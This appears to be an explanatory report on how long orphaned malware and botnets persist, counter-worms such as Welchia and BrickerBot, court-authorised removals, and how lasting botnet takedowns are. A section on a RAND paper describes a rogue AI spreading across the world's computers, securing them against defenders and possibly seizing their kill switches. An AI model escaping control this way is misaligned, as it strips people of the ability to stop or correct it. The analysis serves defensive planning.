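In early 2011, SecurityWeek reported that at least 4 million addresses a day were trying to reach Conficker's update servers, which it took to mean about 2 million computers. The internet data company DomainTools gave a figure of more than 700,000 addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, or around autumn 2015. The two counts are about 4.7 years apart, so

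T = 4.7 × 0.693 / ln(4,000,000/700,000) ≈ 1.9 years

Asghari and colleagues' median rate of decline gives a half-life of about 1.5 years. The two results are reasonably close, given that both published counts are rounded minimums. The calculation also assumes that the two organisations counted the same way. If the 700,000 addresses took longer than a day to collect, the true half-life was shorter.

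An infection's half-life can lengthen over time because the machines that are easiest to clean are cleaned first. Suppose a worm infects 900,000 well-maintained machines, where the infection has a half-life of six months, and 100,000 neglected machines, where it has a half-life of five years.

| Years later | Maintained machines | Neglected machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
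| 1 | 225,000 | 87,000 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 56,000 | 76,000 | 132,000 |
| 5 | 900 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| 10 | Almost none | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The total falls by more than two-thirds in the first year but then takes about five years to halve from 51,000. At the first year's rate of decline, only about nine machines would still be infected after ten years.

Conficker's decline did not visibly slow in this way before the records ended in 2014. In nearly every country, the botnet kept shrinking by about the same percentage each year. The better-maintained machines may already have left the botnet by the time the decline began. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did, so the owners of infected computers were less likely than average to upgrade. The worldwide decline could slow even if each country's rate stayed constant, because the countries with the slowest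 cleanup would account for a growing share of the remaining infections.

Sinkhole counts also leave out machines that cannot reach the internet. If Conficker's daily count had kept halving every 1.9 years, the sinkholes would record only about 12,000 addresses a day by late 2026. Carhart and Hoff were still finding Conficker that year on isolated industrial networks.

### The PlugX worm

PlugX is a remote-control program that Chinese hacking groups have used for more than 15 years. One version, built in 2020, spreads through USB drives. A person who opens an infected drive sees what look like the usual files, while the malware installs itself on the computer and then copies itself onto other drives plugged into it. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes outbreaks in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and in Ghana, nearly halfway around the world, the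 following January.

The samples in that account all contacted the same IP address. By September 2023 the server there no longer responded, and the security company Sekoia got control of the address for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that infected machines were soon sending the address about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, Sekoia recorded requests from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. Much of the gap probably comes from machines whose addresses changed.

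The gap was similar in the United States. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, while the FBI later deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. That is nearly 11 addresses for each computer or network cleaned, though owners may have cleaned or replaced some machines before the FBI acted.

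Aimé and Meslay called the worm nearly unstoppable because it spreads through portable drives. Cleaning a computer doesn't remove the worm from an infected drive in somebody's desk, and that drive can infect the same computer again years later.

### WannaCry's kill switch

When WannaCry starts, it tries to contact a particular web domain and stops if it gets a response. Nobody owned that domain when the outbreak began in May 2017. A researcher registered it, which stopped copies that could reach it from spreading or encrypting files. This "kill switch" left the malware on infected machines, and it works only as long as somebody keeps the domain online.

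On a network with no internet access, WannaCry gets no response from its kill-switch domain and continues to spread. Carhart and Hoff point out that a company that isolated its factory for security may be more exposed to the worm than one that did not. Defenders can fix this by setting up an internal server that answers in the domain's place, but this does not help against altered copies that spread whether or not the domain responds.

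Some versions still spread but never encrypt anything. They probably last longer than the original because their victims see no ransom demand. Even so, their constant searching for machines to infect can overload old network equipment and delay the messages that industrial machines depend on.

### What orphaned infections can still do

An infection can persist for years without becoming more capable. Over ten months, Mohammed and colleagues found only five versions of Mozi's malware and five sets of instructions circulating among the bots, none of them new. Mozi accounted for 81% of the addresses that sent attacks to the researchers' monitoring system but only 3% of the traffic.

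The old functions can still cause harm. Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, claims that Conficker has done more damage to industrial organisations than China, Russia and Iran combined. Dragos sells protection against such threats and gives no figures for the comparison, but its staff have handled cases in which old malware crashed computers and disrupted operations.

An AI agent might write new code after its operator is gone, but malware with no operator lasts longest on cheap routers and 20-year-old control computers, which could not run a large model.

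### Who inherits an abandoned network

An orphaned botnet can become dangerous again if somebody new takes control of it. Whoever held PlugX's address could send commands to every machine that connected, because the malware did not verify who sent them. Sekoia bought the address for $7 and could have used the botnet for its own purposes, as could anyone else who had bought it first. Taking over Conficker or Mozi would also require the original signing key.

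watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, published in January 2025, tested how many abandoned infections a stranger could inherit. The company studied web shells, which are programs that intruders leave on a web server so they can control it later. Many intruders use free web shells written by someone else, and some of those authors had hidden a second way in for themselves. When an intruder used one of these shells, it secretly reported the server's location to a domain the author owned. In at least one case, it also sent the intruder's password.

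Many of the authors had since let their domains expire. watchTowr Labs registered more than 40 of these domains for about $20 each. Without searching for vulnerable servers, it received requests from more than 4,000 compromised systems, including ones belonging to governments in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria and universities in Thailand, China and South Korea. One web shell accounted for over 3,900 of these systems. The company recorded the requests but did not try to use the access, so it is not certain that it could have controlled every system.

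If watchTowr had let the domains expire again, someone else could have bought them, so it gave them to the Shadowserver Foundation to run as sinkholes. Somebody has to pay for such sinkholes for as long as infected machines keep connecting. Shadowserver (2025) put its running costs at about $5 million or more a year and reported that less than 1% of the organisations receiving its free daily reports helped fund it.

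## Removing malware from other people's machines

Sekoia could have sent commands to every computer that contacted the address it bought for $7. But changing a stranger's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the change removes malware. Some programmers have done it anyway with a counter-worm, a self-spreading program written to remove or block another self-spreading program. More recently, governments have done it with a judge's permission.

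### Welchia

Blaster, a worm that exploited a flaw in Windows, appeared on 11 August 2003 and infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July. On 18 August somebody released Welchia, a worm that used the same flaw. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reports that Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found and tried to download Microsoft's patch.

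Welchia came too late to prevent most infections. The number of machines visibly spreading Blaster began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and then halved about every 12 hours for four days. Welchia also did not eliminate Blaster. A year later, as many as 4,100 internet addresses a day were still spreading it.

Welchia also did more damage to networks than Blaster had. It searched for targets by sending test messages so fast that they clogged the networks it was on. The US Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster off its internal network but did not yet recognise Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 of the Navy's PCs nearly stopped. The Navy had Microsoft's patch but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. According to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm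 to level four threat* (2003), a Symantec manager complained that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

The motives of Welchia's author are also in doubt. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, point out that the worm left a back door on the machines it patched. They think it installed the patch to avoid infecting a machine twice and removed Blaster because Blaster made machines unstable.

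### Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot

Wifatch, discovered in 2014, got into home routers and other devices through weak passwords. It removed other malware, shut down the Telnet login service and left a message telling owners to change their passwords. Symantec (2015) estimated that it was on tens of thousands of devices and saw no malicious use of them over several months. But it also had back doors that accepted only commands signed by its developers. When asked whether owners should trust them, the developers replied, "Of course not, you should secure your device." They also admitted that somebody could steal their signing key.

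Hajime appeared in October 2016 and competed with Mirai for the same devices, using Mirai's list of usernames and passwords plus two more pairs. It blocked four network ports that attackers often used and displayed a signed message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". Symantec found no attack code in it beyond the code that spread it, but the author could add new functions at any time.

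Hajime's protection did not last, because it made its changes only in memory. A restart erased them and left the device open to whichever program found it next. If Hajime and Mirai bots search equally fast, Hajime's chance of reaching a device first is its share of all the bots. With 50,000 Hajime bots and 100,000 Mirai bots, roughly in line with estimates for early 2017, that chance is one in three. Hajime could improve its odds only by growing. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) found that Hajime regularly added new ways to break into devices, and the University of Maryland's *Internet of Things at UMD* puts its peak at more than 95,000 active bots. From outside, this growth was hard to distinguish from a criminal building a botnet for later use.

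BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, wanted to stop Mirai from infecting devices, even if that meant destroying them. Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* summarises an interview in which Janit0r described 84 routines for securing devices and a "Plan B" of erasing the storage of those too badly designed to protect. By December 2017 Janit0r claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices.

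Nobody has confirmed the figure of 10 million devices, which would be more than 16 times Mirai's peak of 600,000 infected devices. *BrickerBot*, by the security company F5, treats it as a blip among the 8.4 billion connected devices expected that year, although most of those were never vulnerable to Mirai. F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on such devices in 2017 and suspected that vigilante programs might be the reason, but it lacked the data to check.

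The damage is not much clearer. In April 2017 customers of Sierra Tel, a US internet provider, lost their connections, and SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* reports that the company needed nearly two weeks to repair the modems. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network but that other malware had infected the same modems. In July an attack hit modems belonging to customers of BSNL, an Indian state-owned provider. Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, puts the number at 60,000 modems and questions whether BrickerBot was responsible, while Business Insider India's *Using BSNL broadband?* (2017) reports the company's figure of at least 2,000. An owner who lost a device might also have replaced it with one that was just as insecure.

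### Should anyone release a counter-worm?

Many owners never install patches, and persuading them is slow. A counter-worm can clean their machines without their cooperation. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed converting a captured worm into one that removes the original, and reported that this was effective in simulations based on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer.

Weaver and Ellis ran a less favourable simulation. In their version, a malicious worm spreads among 300,000 vulnerable machines, and an equally fast counter-worm starts from a single machine once the first worm has infected 30. Two worms that grow at the same rate stay in the same proportion, so the counter-worm should end up with about

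1/(1 + 30) ≈ 3%

of the machines. In the median run it protected slightly fewer than that. The malicious worm in this simulation doubles about every 50 seconds at first, so it reaches 30 machines in about four minutes. Defenders who took any longer would save even less. A counter-worm could use a faster way of finding targets, but the malicious worm's author could have used it too.

A counter-worm also has trouble getting into machines that are already infected. Malware commonly closes the hole it came through, as Mirai did, to keep rivals out. The counter-worm then needs another flaw in the machine or a mistake in the malware.

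Even a fast, well-written counter-worm can get out of its operator's control. If someone enters a wrong address in an ordinary scanning program, it contacts one wrong machine, but a worm with the same error can infect that machine and spread from there, for instance when someone carries an infected laptop to another company's network. Schneier (2008) argues in *Benevolent Worms* that better engineering cannot solve this problem, because each feature of good software distribution makes a worm spread less well. Good distribution adapts to each machine and lets people choose what to install, stop or undo the installation, and see where the software is.

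One of Schneier's readers defended counter-worms by arguing that they would only reach machines that a malicious worm was going to infect anyway. That was not true of the Navy's network, which had kept Blaster out. Another reader compared a vulnerable server to a fire that its owner has no right to keep burning. He or she accepted that people normally deserve due process before the authorities touch their property, but thought a separate legal case for every unpatched machine would cost far too much. American courts have since reduced that cost by letting one warrant cover thousands of machines.

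The legal objection does not apply on a network with a single owner. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests that companies and government agencies could use such defences on their own networks. Weaver and Ellis reply that an owner with legitimate access can instead install a patch-management system, which reaches exactly the right machines and can work faster than a worm.

### Removal with a court's permission

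Court-authorised removal usually works through the malware's own command channel. Investigators take over or imitate the server that the bots contact, and send a command that makes the malware stop or delete itself. The command goes only to machines that already have the malware and, unlike a counter-worm, does not spread. Investigators can stop sending it if something goes wrong.

The US government first disabled malware on other people's machines on a large scale in April 2011. The target was Coreflood, which stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers. A federal court in Connecticut allowed the Justice Department to replace Coreflood's command-and-control servers with servers run by a non-profit. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the new servers, they sent it Coreflood's own command to stop running. The malware started again whenever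 the computer did, so the servers had to keep sending the command. Within about ten days, daily contacts from US machines fell from nearly 800,000 to fewer than 100,000. The FBI asked owners for written consent to delete the malware, and eventually removed it from about 19,000 computers.

Asking every owner would not have worked for a botnet spread across thousands of homes. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let US judges authorise searches only within their own judicial district, one of 94. Since December 2016, it has also let a single judge authorise remote access to computers in five or more districts that an attacker has damaged, or to a computer whose location someone has hidden by technical means. The FBI relied on this change against the Kelihos botnet in 2017, though it only redirected the bots.

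In early 2021 attackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells on them. Many owners removed the shells or patched their servers after Microsoft's warning in March, but hundreds did not. In April a Texas court let the FBI send a command through each remaining shell that made the server delete the shell. Police abroad uninstalled the Emotet malware the same month.

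Removing Snake took more preparation. Russia's FSB intelligence service had used the malware for spying for nearly 20 years. FBI analysts worked out how copies of Snake communicated, then built a program called Perseus that could send commands to them. In May 2023 the FBI used Perseus to make the copies on US computers overwrite essential parts of themselves. That August, the FBI also uninstalled QakBot, a loader that installs other malware.

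In January 2024, the FBI announced that it had deleted malware from hundreds of routers in the KV botnet, which was made up mostly of old Cisco and Netgear models. Chinese state hackers had used the botnet to hide the origin of their attacks on US infrastructure. In February, the FBI announced a similar operation against Moobot, a criminal botnet based on Mirai that Russian military intelligence had adapted for its own use. The FBI used Moobot itself to delete malicious files from the routers, then changed their firewall settings to block remote management.

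The PlugX malware had a built-in command to delete itself. French police began using it with Sekoia's help in July 2024. A Pennsylvania court gave the FBI the first of nine warrants in August. By the time the last one expired in January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from 4,258 US computers and networks.

In November 2026 authorities acted against Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through hacked websites and used to sell ransomware gangs access to infected computers. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a court-authorised operation that removed it from over 100 servers. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, gives Europol's figure of 681 cleaned websites. Both figures can be right because one server can host many websites and police in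 nine countries took part. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and cleaning a website does not remove the malware from computers that were already infected through it.

### The limits of a removal command

A US warrant does not give the FBI authority over computers abroad. PlugX had spread worldwide, so Sekoia offered to help each government remove it under that country's laws. Computers in countries that did not take part stayed infected.

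Rule 41 requires investigators to make reasonable efforts to notify owners, but the notice can be electronic and can come after the operation. For the Exchange servers, the FBI emailed the owners it could identify and asked internet providers to notify others. Home users are harder to reach because investigators may know only an IP address. An owner could therefore never learn that their machine was infected or that investigators removed the malware.

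A removal command can also damage a machine. The consent form for Coreflood warned owners of this, even though the FBI had tested the command. Before the KV operation, the FBI tested its commands on the relevant router models. The FBI cannot test every combination of hardware and software, and the risk is higher on the old industrial computers that Carhart and Hoff describe.

Deleting malware usually leaves a machine open to reinfection by the same route. The FBI did not patch the Exchange servers or look for other malware on them. Restarting the KV routers undid the blocks the FBI had added, and many of the routers were too old to receive security updates. Resetting a Moobot router to factory settings could restore the default password that had let the attackers in. Aimé and Meslay described a way to remove PlugX from infected USB drives as well as computers, but it could clean a drive only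 if someone plugged it in during the operation, and cleaning it meant changing files on people's personal storage.

Finally, defenders need a command that the malware will accept. Whoever shut down Mozi had its signing key, but the defenders fighting Conficker did not have that worm's key. Without the key or a flaw to exploit, defenders can isolate infected machines but can't clean them remotely through the malware's command channel.

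### RAND's self-spreading programs

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Two of its three options, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space and shutting down the internet, would do enormous harm, and Vermeer doubts that either would be reliable. The third is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI.

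"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and waste processing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. A "hunter-killer" program would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into machines and stay there, which Vermeer assumes would be practical because a rogue AI with the same abilities would already exist. Vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. A hunter-killer would have to remain under human control, but Vermeer suspects that the restrictions needed for this might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

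Counter-worms also give reason to doubt Vermeer's assumption, made in a footnote, that the rogue AI has not secured its machines against the vermin. Even Mirai secured the machines it infected in a basic way, and a capable AI could patch far more thoroughly, so a program arriving later would often be unable to get in.

The rogue AI would also have a head start, but Vermeer suggests defenders might be able to make up for it by running hunter-killers on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal or buy its computing power. Weaver and Ellis started their counter-worm from one machine. If defenders instead started from 90,000 machines and the rogue AI were on 10,000, the same arithmetic would give defenders about 90% of the vulnerable machines that neither side had reached. They would still have to remove the rogue AI from its first 10,000.

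Vermin, programs meant to use up computing resources that a rogue AI could otherwise use, look less promising. Filling home and office computers with them would inconvenience the owners without taking much from an AI that needs powerful processors. They might also hinder defenders. Welchia was not designed to use up resources, but it still hindered the administrators who were trying to remove Blaster.

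Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but warns that the rogue AI might find and use it. Wifatch's creators saw the same danger in their signing key. Welchia was simply set to delete itself once the computer's clock reached 2004. This left no remote trigger for anyone to misuse, but it also meant that the deletion could not be brought forward when the worm slowed down the Navy's network.

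A government facing the emergency that Vermeer describes might accept a counter-worm that breaks some computers and runs without their owners' consent. But Weaver and Ellis warn that a country could treat damage to its computers from a foreign worm as an act of war. ESET has proposed that governments check any malicious code they plan to release against the familiar objections to "good viruses". This check would be easier to do before a crisis than during one.

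Vermeer concludes that AI programs are more likely to work than the other two options but are still highly speculative, and recommends prevention and advance planning with other countries. Without such planning, cooperation can take a long time. The first official removals of the PlugX worm began ten months after Sekoia took control of its server address.

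## How long botnet takedowns last

Removing malware from infected computers does not stop its operators from infecting others. In August 2023 the FBI sent an uninstaller to computers infected with QakBot, which installs other malware, after finding more than 700,000 of them worldwide. By December somebody was emailing QakBot to new victims.

### Three meanings of success

A takedown can succeed by keeping the malware from coming back, keeping its operators out of business or reducing harm to victims. People often disagree about a takedown because they have different goals in mind. After security companies took over the second version of Kelihos in March 2012, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). The companies had taken the second version's machines from the operator, but a commentator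 for CircleID (2012) called the claim to have taken down Kelihos false because the gang and its core servers were largely unaffected.

The table lists 11 operations, some of which earlier sections describe in detail.

| Target and date | What defenders seized or disabled | Arrests at the time | Return of the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock, March 2011 | Servers at five US hosting companies | None | None known |
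| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | Peer lists, domains, servers | None, one man charged | A variant without the P2P network after about six weeks |
| Kelihos, April 2017 | Peer lists, domains | Operator | None known |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | None | New campaigns within about three months |
| Emotet, January 2021 | At least 700 servers | None announced | Almost ten months |
| QakBot, August 2023 | Servers, cryptocurrency | None | Three and a half months |
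| LummaC2, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | None | Weeks |
| Danabot, May 2025 | Servers | None, 16 people charged | About six months |
| StealC, June 2026 | Servers, domains | None announced | Less than five months |
| Sality, August 2026 | Peer lists, domains | None | None reported by early December |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | 14 servers, 218 domains | None | Too early to tell |

Excluding the two most recent cases, the malware stayed gone after two of the nine takedowns, or three if the GameOver Zeus variant doesn't count as a return. Only the Kelihos operation clearly put the main operator out of business. Harm probably fell for a while after most of the nine, but hardly anyone measured it. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the counts can't be used as success rates.

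### Four botnets that came back

Microsoft obtained a US court order against TrickBot in October 2020. Within about a week, Microsoft had identified 128 servers, including 59 that TrickBot's operators had added after the takedown began. It disabled all but eight of them. TrickBot still recovered and later helped bring back Emotet.

QakBot's return in December 2023 was small, but the takedown appears to have hurt the botnet more than its operators' business. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian, as QakBot's leader. They alleged that he and his associates had kept attacking companies by other means after losing the botnet.

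Criminals rented the malware LummaC2 to steal passwords. US authorities seized two of its domains on 19 May 2025. The next day its administrators told customers about three new ones, which the authorities seized a day later. Microsoft separately acted against about 2,300 more. But the security company Trend Micro found that LummaC2's activity had returned to near its usual level by July.

Danabot, another rented program for stealing banking details, lost its servers the same week. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* includes it among the malware that later resurfaced. A new version appeared in November 2025.

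### Domains that the seizures missed

A takedown can also fail immediately because defenders miss part of the network. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, developed a way to look for such gaps. They started with the domains named in a court order and used an internet provider's records to find the IP addresses those domains had pointed to in the week before the takedown. They then listed every other domain that had pointed to the same addresses, excluding very popular websites. This can reveal domains missing from the order, because operators often keep the same server when they change domains.

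To judge how much a takedown had missed, they compared how often people's computers looked up the two sets of domains over 14 days:

ratio = median daily lookups of related domains ÷ median daily lookups of seized domains

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed important domains. The researchers calculated one ratio for related domains that known malware had contacted and another for related domains with a bad reputation.

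| Takedown | Ratio for domains contacted by known malware | Ratio for domains with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| A Zeus botnet, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The largest gap was at 3322.org, a Chinese domain where the Nitol botnet and other malware had many addresses. Microsoft took control of the whole domain and redirected the addresses it considered malicious. The study's figures imply about 32,000 lookups a day for the redirected addresses and 440,000 for related domains that malware had contacted. Some malicious addresses that Microsoft did not redirect kept working, now with enterprise-grade servers behind them.

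The reputation figures are less certain because unrelated websites can share a server with a botnet, and a domain's bad reputation does not prove which botnet it belongs to. Seizing everything on those servers would be the surest way to cut off the operator, but it could also take down legitimate sites.

The Kelihos seizure covered nearly all the domains its malware had contacted, but the malware could fall back on a peer-to-peer network. Nadji and colleagues therefore also ran malware in a laboratory where its usual servers appeared to be down, and recorded what it tried next. Of 45 botnets active in April 2013, 25 had no backup, 17 had a fixed list of spare domains, 2 had a domain generation algorithm and 1 had a peer-to-peer network. The researchers concluded that defenders could probably disable the 42 with no backup or a fixed list through their domains alone. This prediction concerns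 cutting off existing bots and is little evidence of whether the operators could build another botnet.

Their follow-up, *Still Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Perdisci and Antonakakis, 2017), examined two more takedowns. According to *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the follow-up also added the botnet's size to the method's estimate of risk.

### Spam and malware downloads after takedowns

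Edwards (2016), in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, used ten years of spam data to estimate the effects of 12 takedowns. For each internet provider, Edwards divided the number of addresses sending spam each week by the number of customers. The takedowns often did not reduce spam worldwide, and their local effects varied greatly. In related work summarised by Ife and colleagues, Edwards and others found that most effects had nearly disappeared after six weeks, though the effects of server seizures tended to last longer.

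Comparing such data from the weeks before and after a takedown can mislead, because rates can change sharply in a short time. One Pakistani provider's rate rose more than 800-fold in a single week. Long-term trends can also distort the comparison. Rustock had at one point sent nearly half of the world's spam, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011), and spam dropped sharply after its servers went offline in March 2011. But Edwards found that the number of spam-sending addresses had been falling steadily since December 2010, perhaps because of better filters. Another decline began in mid-2012, after Visa tightened its rules for merchants, which made it harder for spammers to collect payments. Rustock's disappearance is good evidence that a botnet can stay gone, but the takedown doesn't explain the whole fall in spam.

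Ife and colleagues tracked three malware families using a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's products. Dorkbot and Upatre declined sharply after operations that included seizures in late 2015. Dridex, a banking trojan, was using more servers at the end of a two-month sinkhole operation than at the start, and kept growing until late February 2016. The sinkhole may have covered Dridex's command servers but not the servers that delivered it to new victims. Dridex's operators also had warning, because police had already arrested one of them.

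In April 2016, Upatre's operators moved its distribution from email services to file-sharing sites and domains that a domain generation algorithm had probably created. They may have been responding to the takedown, but download records cannot show why they switched.

### Two waves against attack-for-hire sites

The most detailed study of repeated takedowns, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), concerns these sites, known as booters. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers instead of using a botnet, but they also depend on servers, domains and paying customers. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues helped law enforcement monitor booters and hosted the warning page that visitors saw after a seizure.

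On 14 December 2022, authorities seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters (DDoS-for-hire services), about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the 48 returned, typically within a day. On 5 May 2023, authorities seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had targeted in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours.

Sites that came back online after December had 80 to 90% fewer visits than before, but attacks recovered much faster. The table shows approximate weekly attacks before and after the December seizures in four datasets, two of them from decoy servers that imitate the kind booters misuse.

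| Source | Before | After | Fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks using UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The last column gives the fall as 1 − e^b, where b is the coefficient for the takedown in the study's statistical model. Hopscotch's coefficient of −0.50 therefore means a fall of 39%. UDP is the method of sending data that booters most often exploit. Netscout saw no significant fall in attacks using TCP, the other main method.

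Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20 to 40% overall, for no more than about six weeks. Even if attacks had stayed that low for all six weeks, the effect would have equalled stopping them completely for 8 to 17 days. Part of the fall may also have had another cause, because two of the four datasets show a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any dataset.

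The two largest booters, responsible for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. New, smaller sites accounted for much of the recovery. An earlier seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018 had a similarly brief effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one of those booters was back within three days on a domain registered six months earlier, and customers' old accounts still worked. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) points out that after the websites were seized, other booters could probably still use the servers that amplified the attacks.

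A takedown that reduces attacks for only a few weeks can still be worthwhile. *Taking Down Booters*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that seizures timed for Christmas or school holidays protect people when they most need it, because attacks usually increase then.

### Operation Endgame

European and North American authorities have repeatedly tried to disrupt loaders and password stealers through Operation Endgame, which had its first large round of seizures in May 2024. The table covers the main rounds up to November 2026.

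| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests or warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Danabot, QakBot, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | More than 300 | About 650 | 20 warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | None announced |
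| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | None |

Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes the warrants as part of an effort to pursue the people behind the malware as well as its servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports that the next round included one arrest, that of VenomRAT's suspected main operator, in Greece.

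Authorities had to hit some targets more than once. TrickBot and Bumblebee were targeted in both 2024 and 2025, and QakBot was added in 2025, almost two years after the FBI's operation against it. StealC was among the targets when authorities disabled 326 servers in June 2026, which Eurojust called a successful takedown (*Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). Otto reports that by November, StealC's operators had rebuilt enough of the network for police to dismantle another 102 servers.

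Server counts measure how much work the police did, but not how much harm they prevented. The operators of a password stealer can replace a hundred lost rented servers in weeks, and criminals can still use the passwords it has already stolen. Endgame's investigators try to limit that harm by giving recovered passwords to services that let people check whether their own were stolen.

### Why some effects last longer

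Operators can regain control of a botnet if a takedown misses even one channel. Kelihos's operators still had its peer-to-peer network in 2011, and LummaC2's administrators announced new domains within a day. The 2017 operation that ended Kelihos closed every channel and included the arrest of its operator.

An arrest does not help much if other people can run the same malware. Dutch police seized 143 Bredolab servers in October 2010, and the botnet's operator was arrested. According to eWeek, researchers kept finding new samples because the malware's developers had sold it as a kit. Even when a botnet depends on one person, police have to be able to reach that person. Authorities have charged people over QakBot and Danabot, but many of the accused live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

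Jurisdiction also affects whether authorities can seize equipment. Rustock's main servers were in seven US cities, so marshals could remove them all under an American court order. Operators can respond by registering their domains with companies outside the United States. American companies had registered 88% of the booter domains seized in December 2022, but only 69% of those seized the following May. Operators can also use bribery to reverse a seizure. Nadji and colleagues recount how the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a domain company to return their domains.

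Criminals who rent out malware also need customers to trust them. British police set up fake booters before the December 2022 seizures and warned people who registered that buying attacks was illegal. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits but were mostly inactive after a week. An earlier advertising campaign may have worked better. Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements with a similar warning, and attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

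LummaC2 also lost customers' trust in the autumn of 2025, after unknown people published personal details of its alleged staff. Trend Micro saw customers move to rivals, including StealC. This hurt LummaC2, but the customers who left had not necessarily given up crime.

Defenders who keep investigating after a takedown get another chance when operators rebuild. The FBI seized Virtualine, a hosting company that tolerated criminal customers, in October 2026. Investigators then traced StealC's rebuilt network to it, according to *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026). Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, thinks that pressure on such hosting companies has left botnet operators with fewer safe places to put their servers. But repeating takedowns doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, as the second wave against booters showed. Vu and colleagues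 suggest that the first wave may have driven out the less committed operators, leaving those most willing to rebuild.

### Why there is no reliable rate of return

These studies don't support a single figure for how many botnets return, because they use different measures and most takedowns never receive a follow-up study. Agencies announce an operation when the servers go offline, and have less reason to publicise a return months later. The agencies' headline figures can also be confusing. Some reports of the November 2026 operation describe 6.4 million victims, while others describe 6.4 million credentials stolen from about 40,000 victims, a 160-fold difference in the number of victims.

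Famous botnets get most of the attention. They may be unusually likely to return after a takedown because their operators have money and experienced staff, but they may also be unusually hard to revive because police watch for them.

Ife and colleagues grouped malware by the names antivirus companies gave it, so a gang that switched to a new program, as Dyre's members did with TrickBot, would seem to have stopped. New samples of an old program may also come from somebody who bought or copied the code, which could make the original gang seem active after it had stopped.

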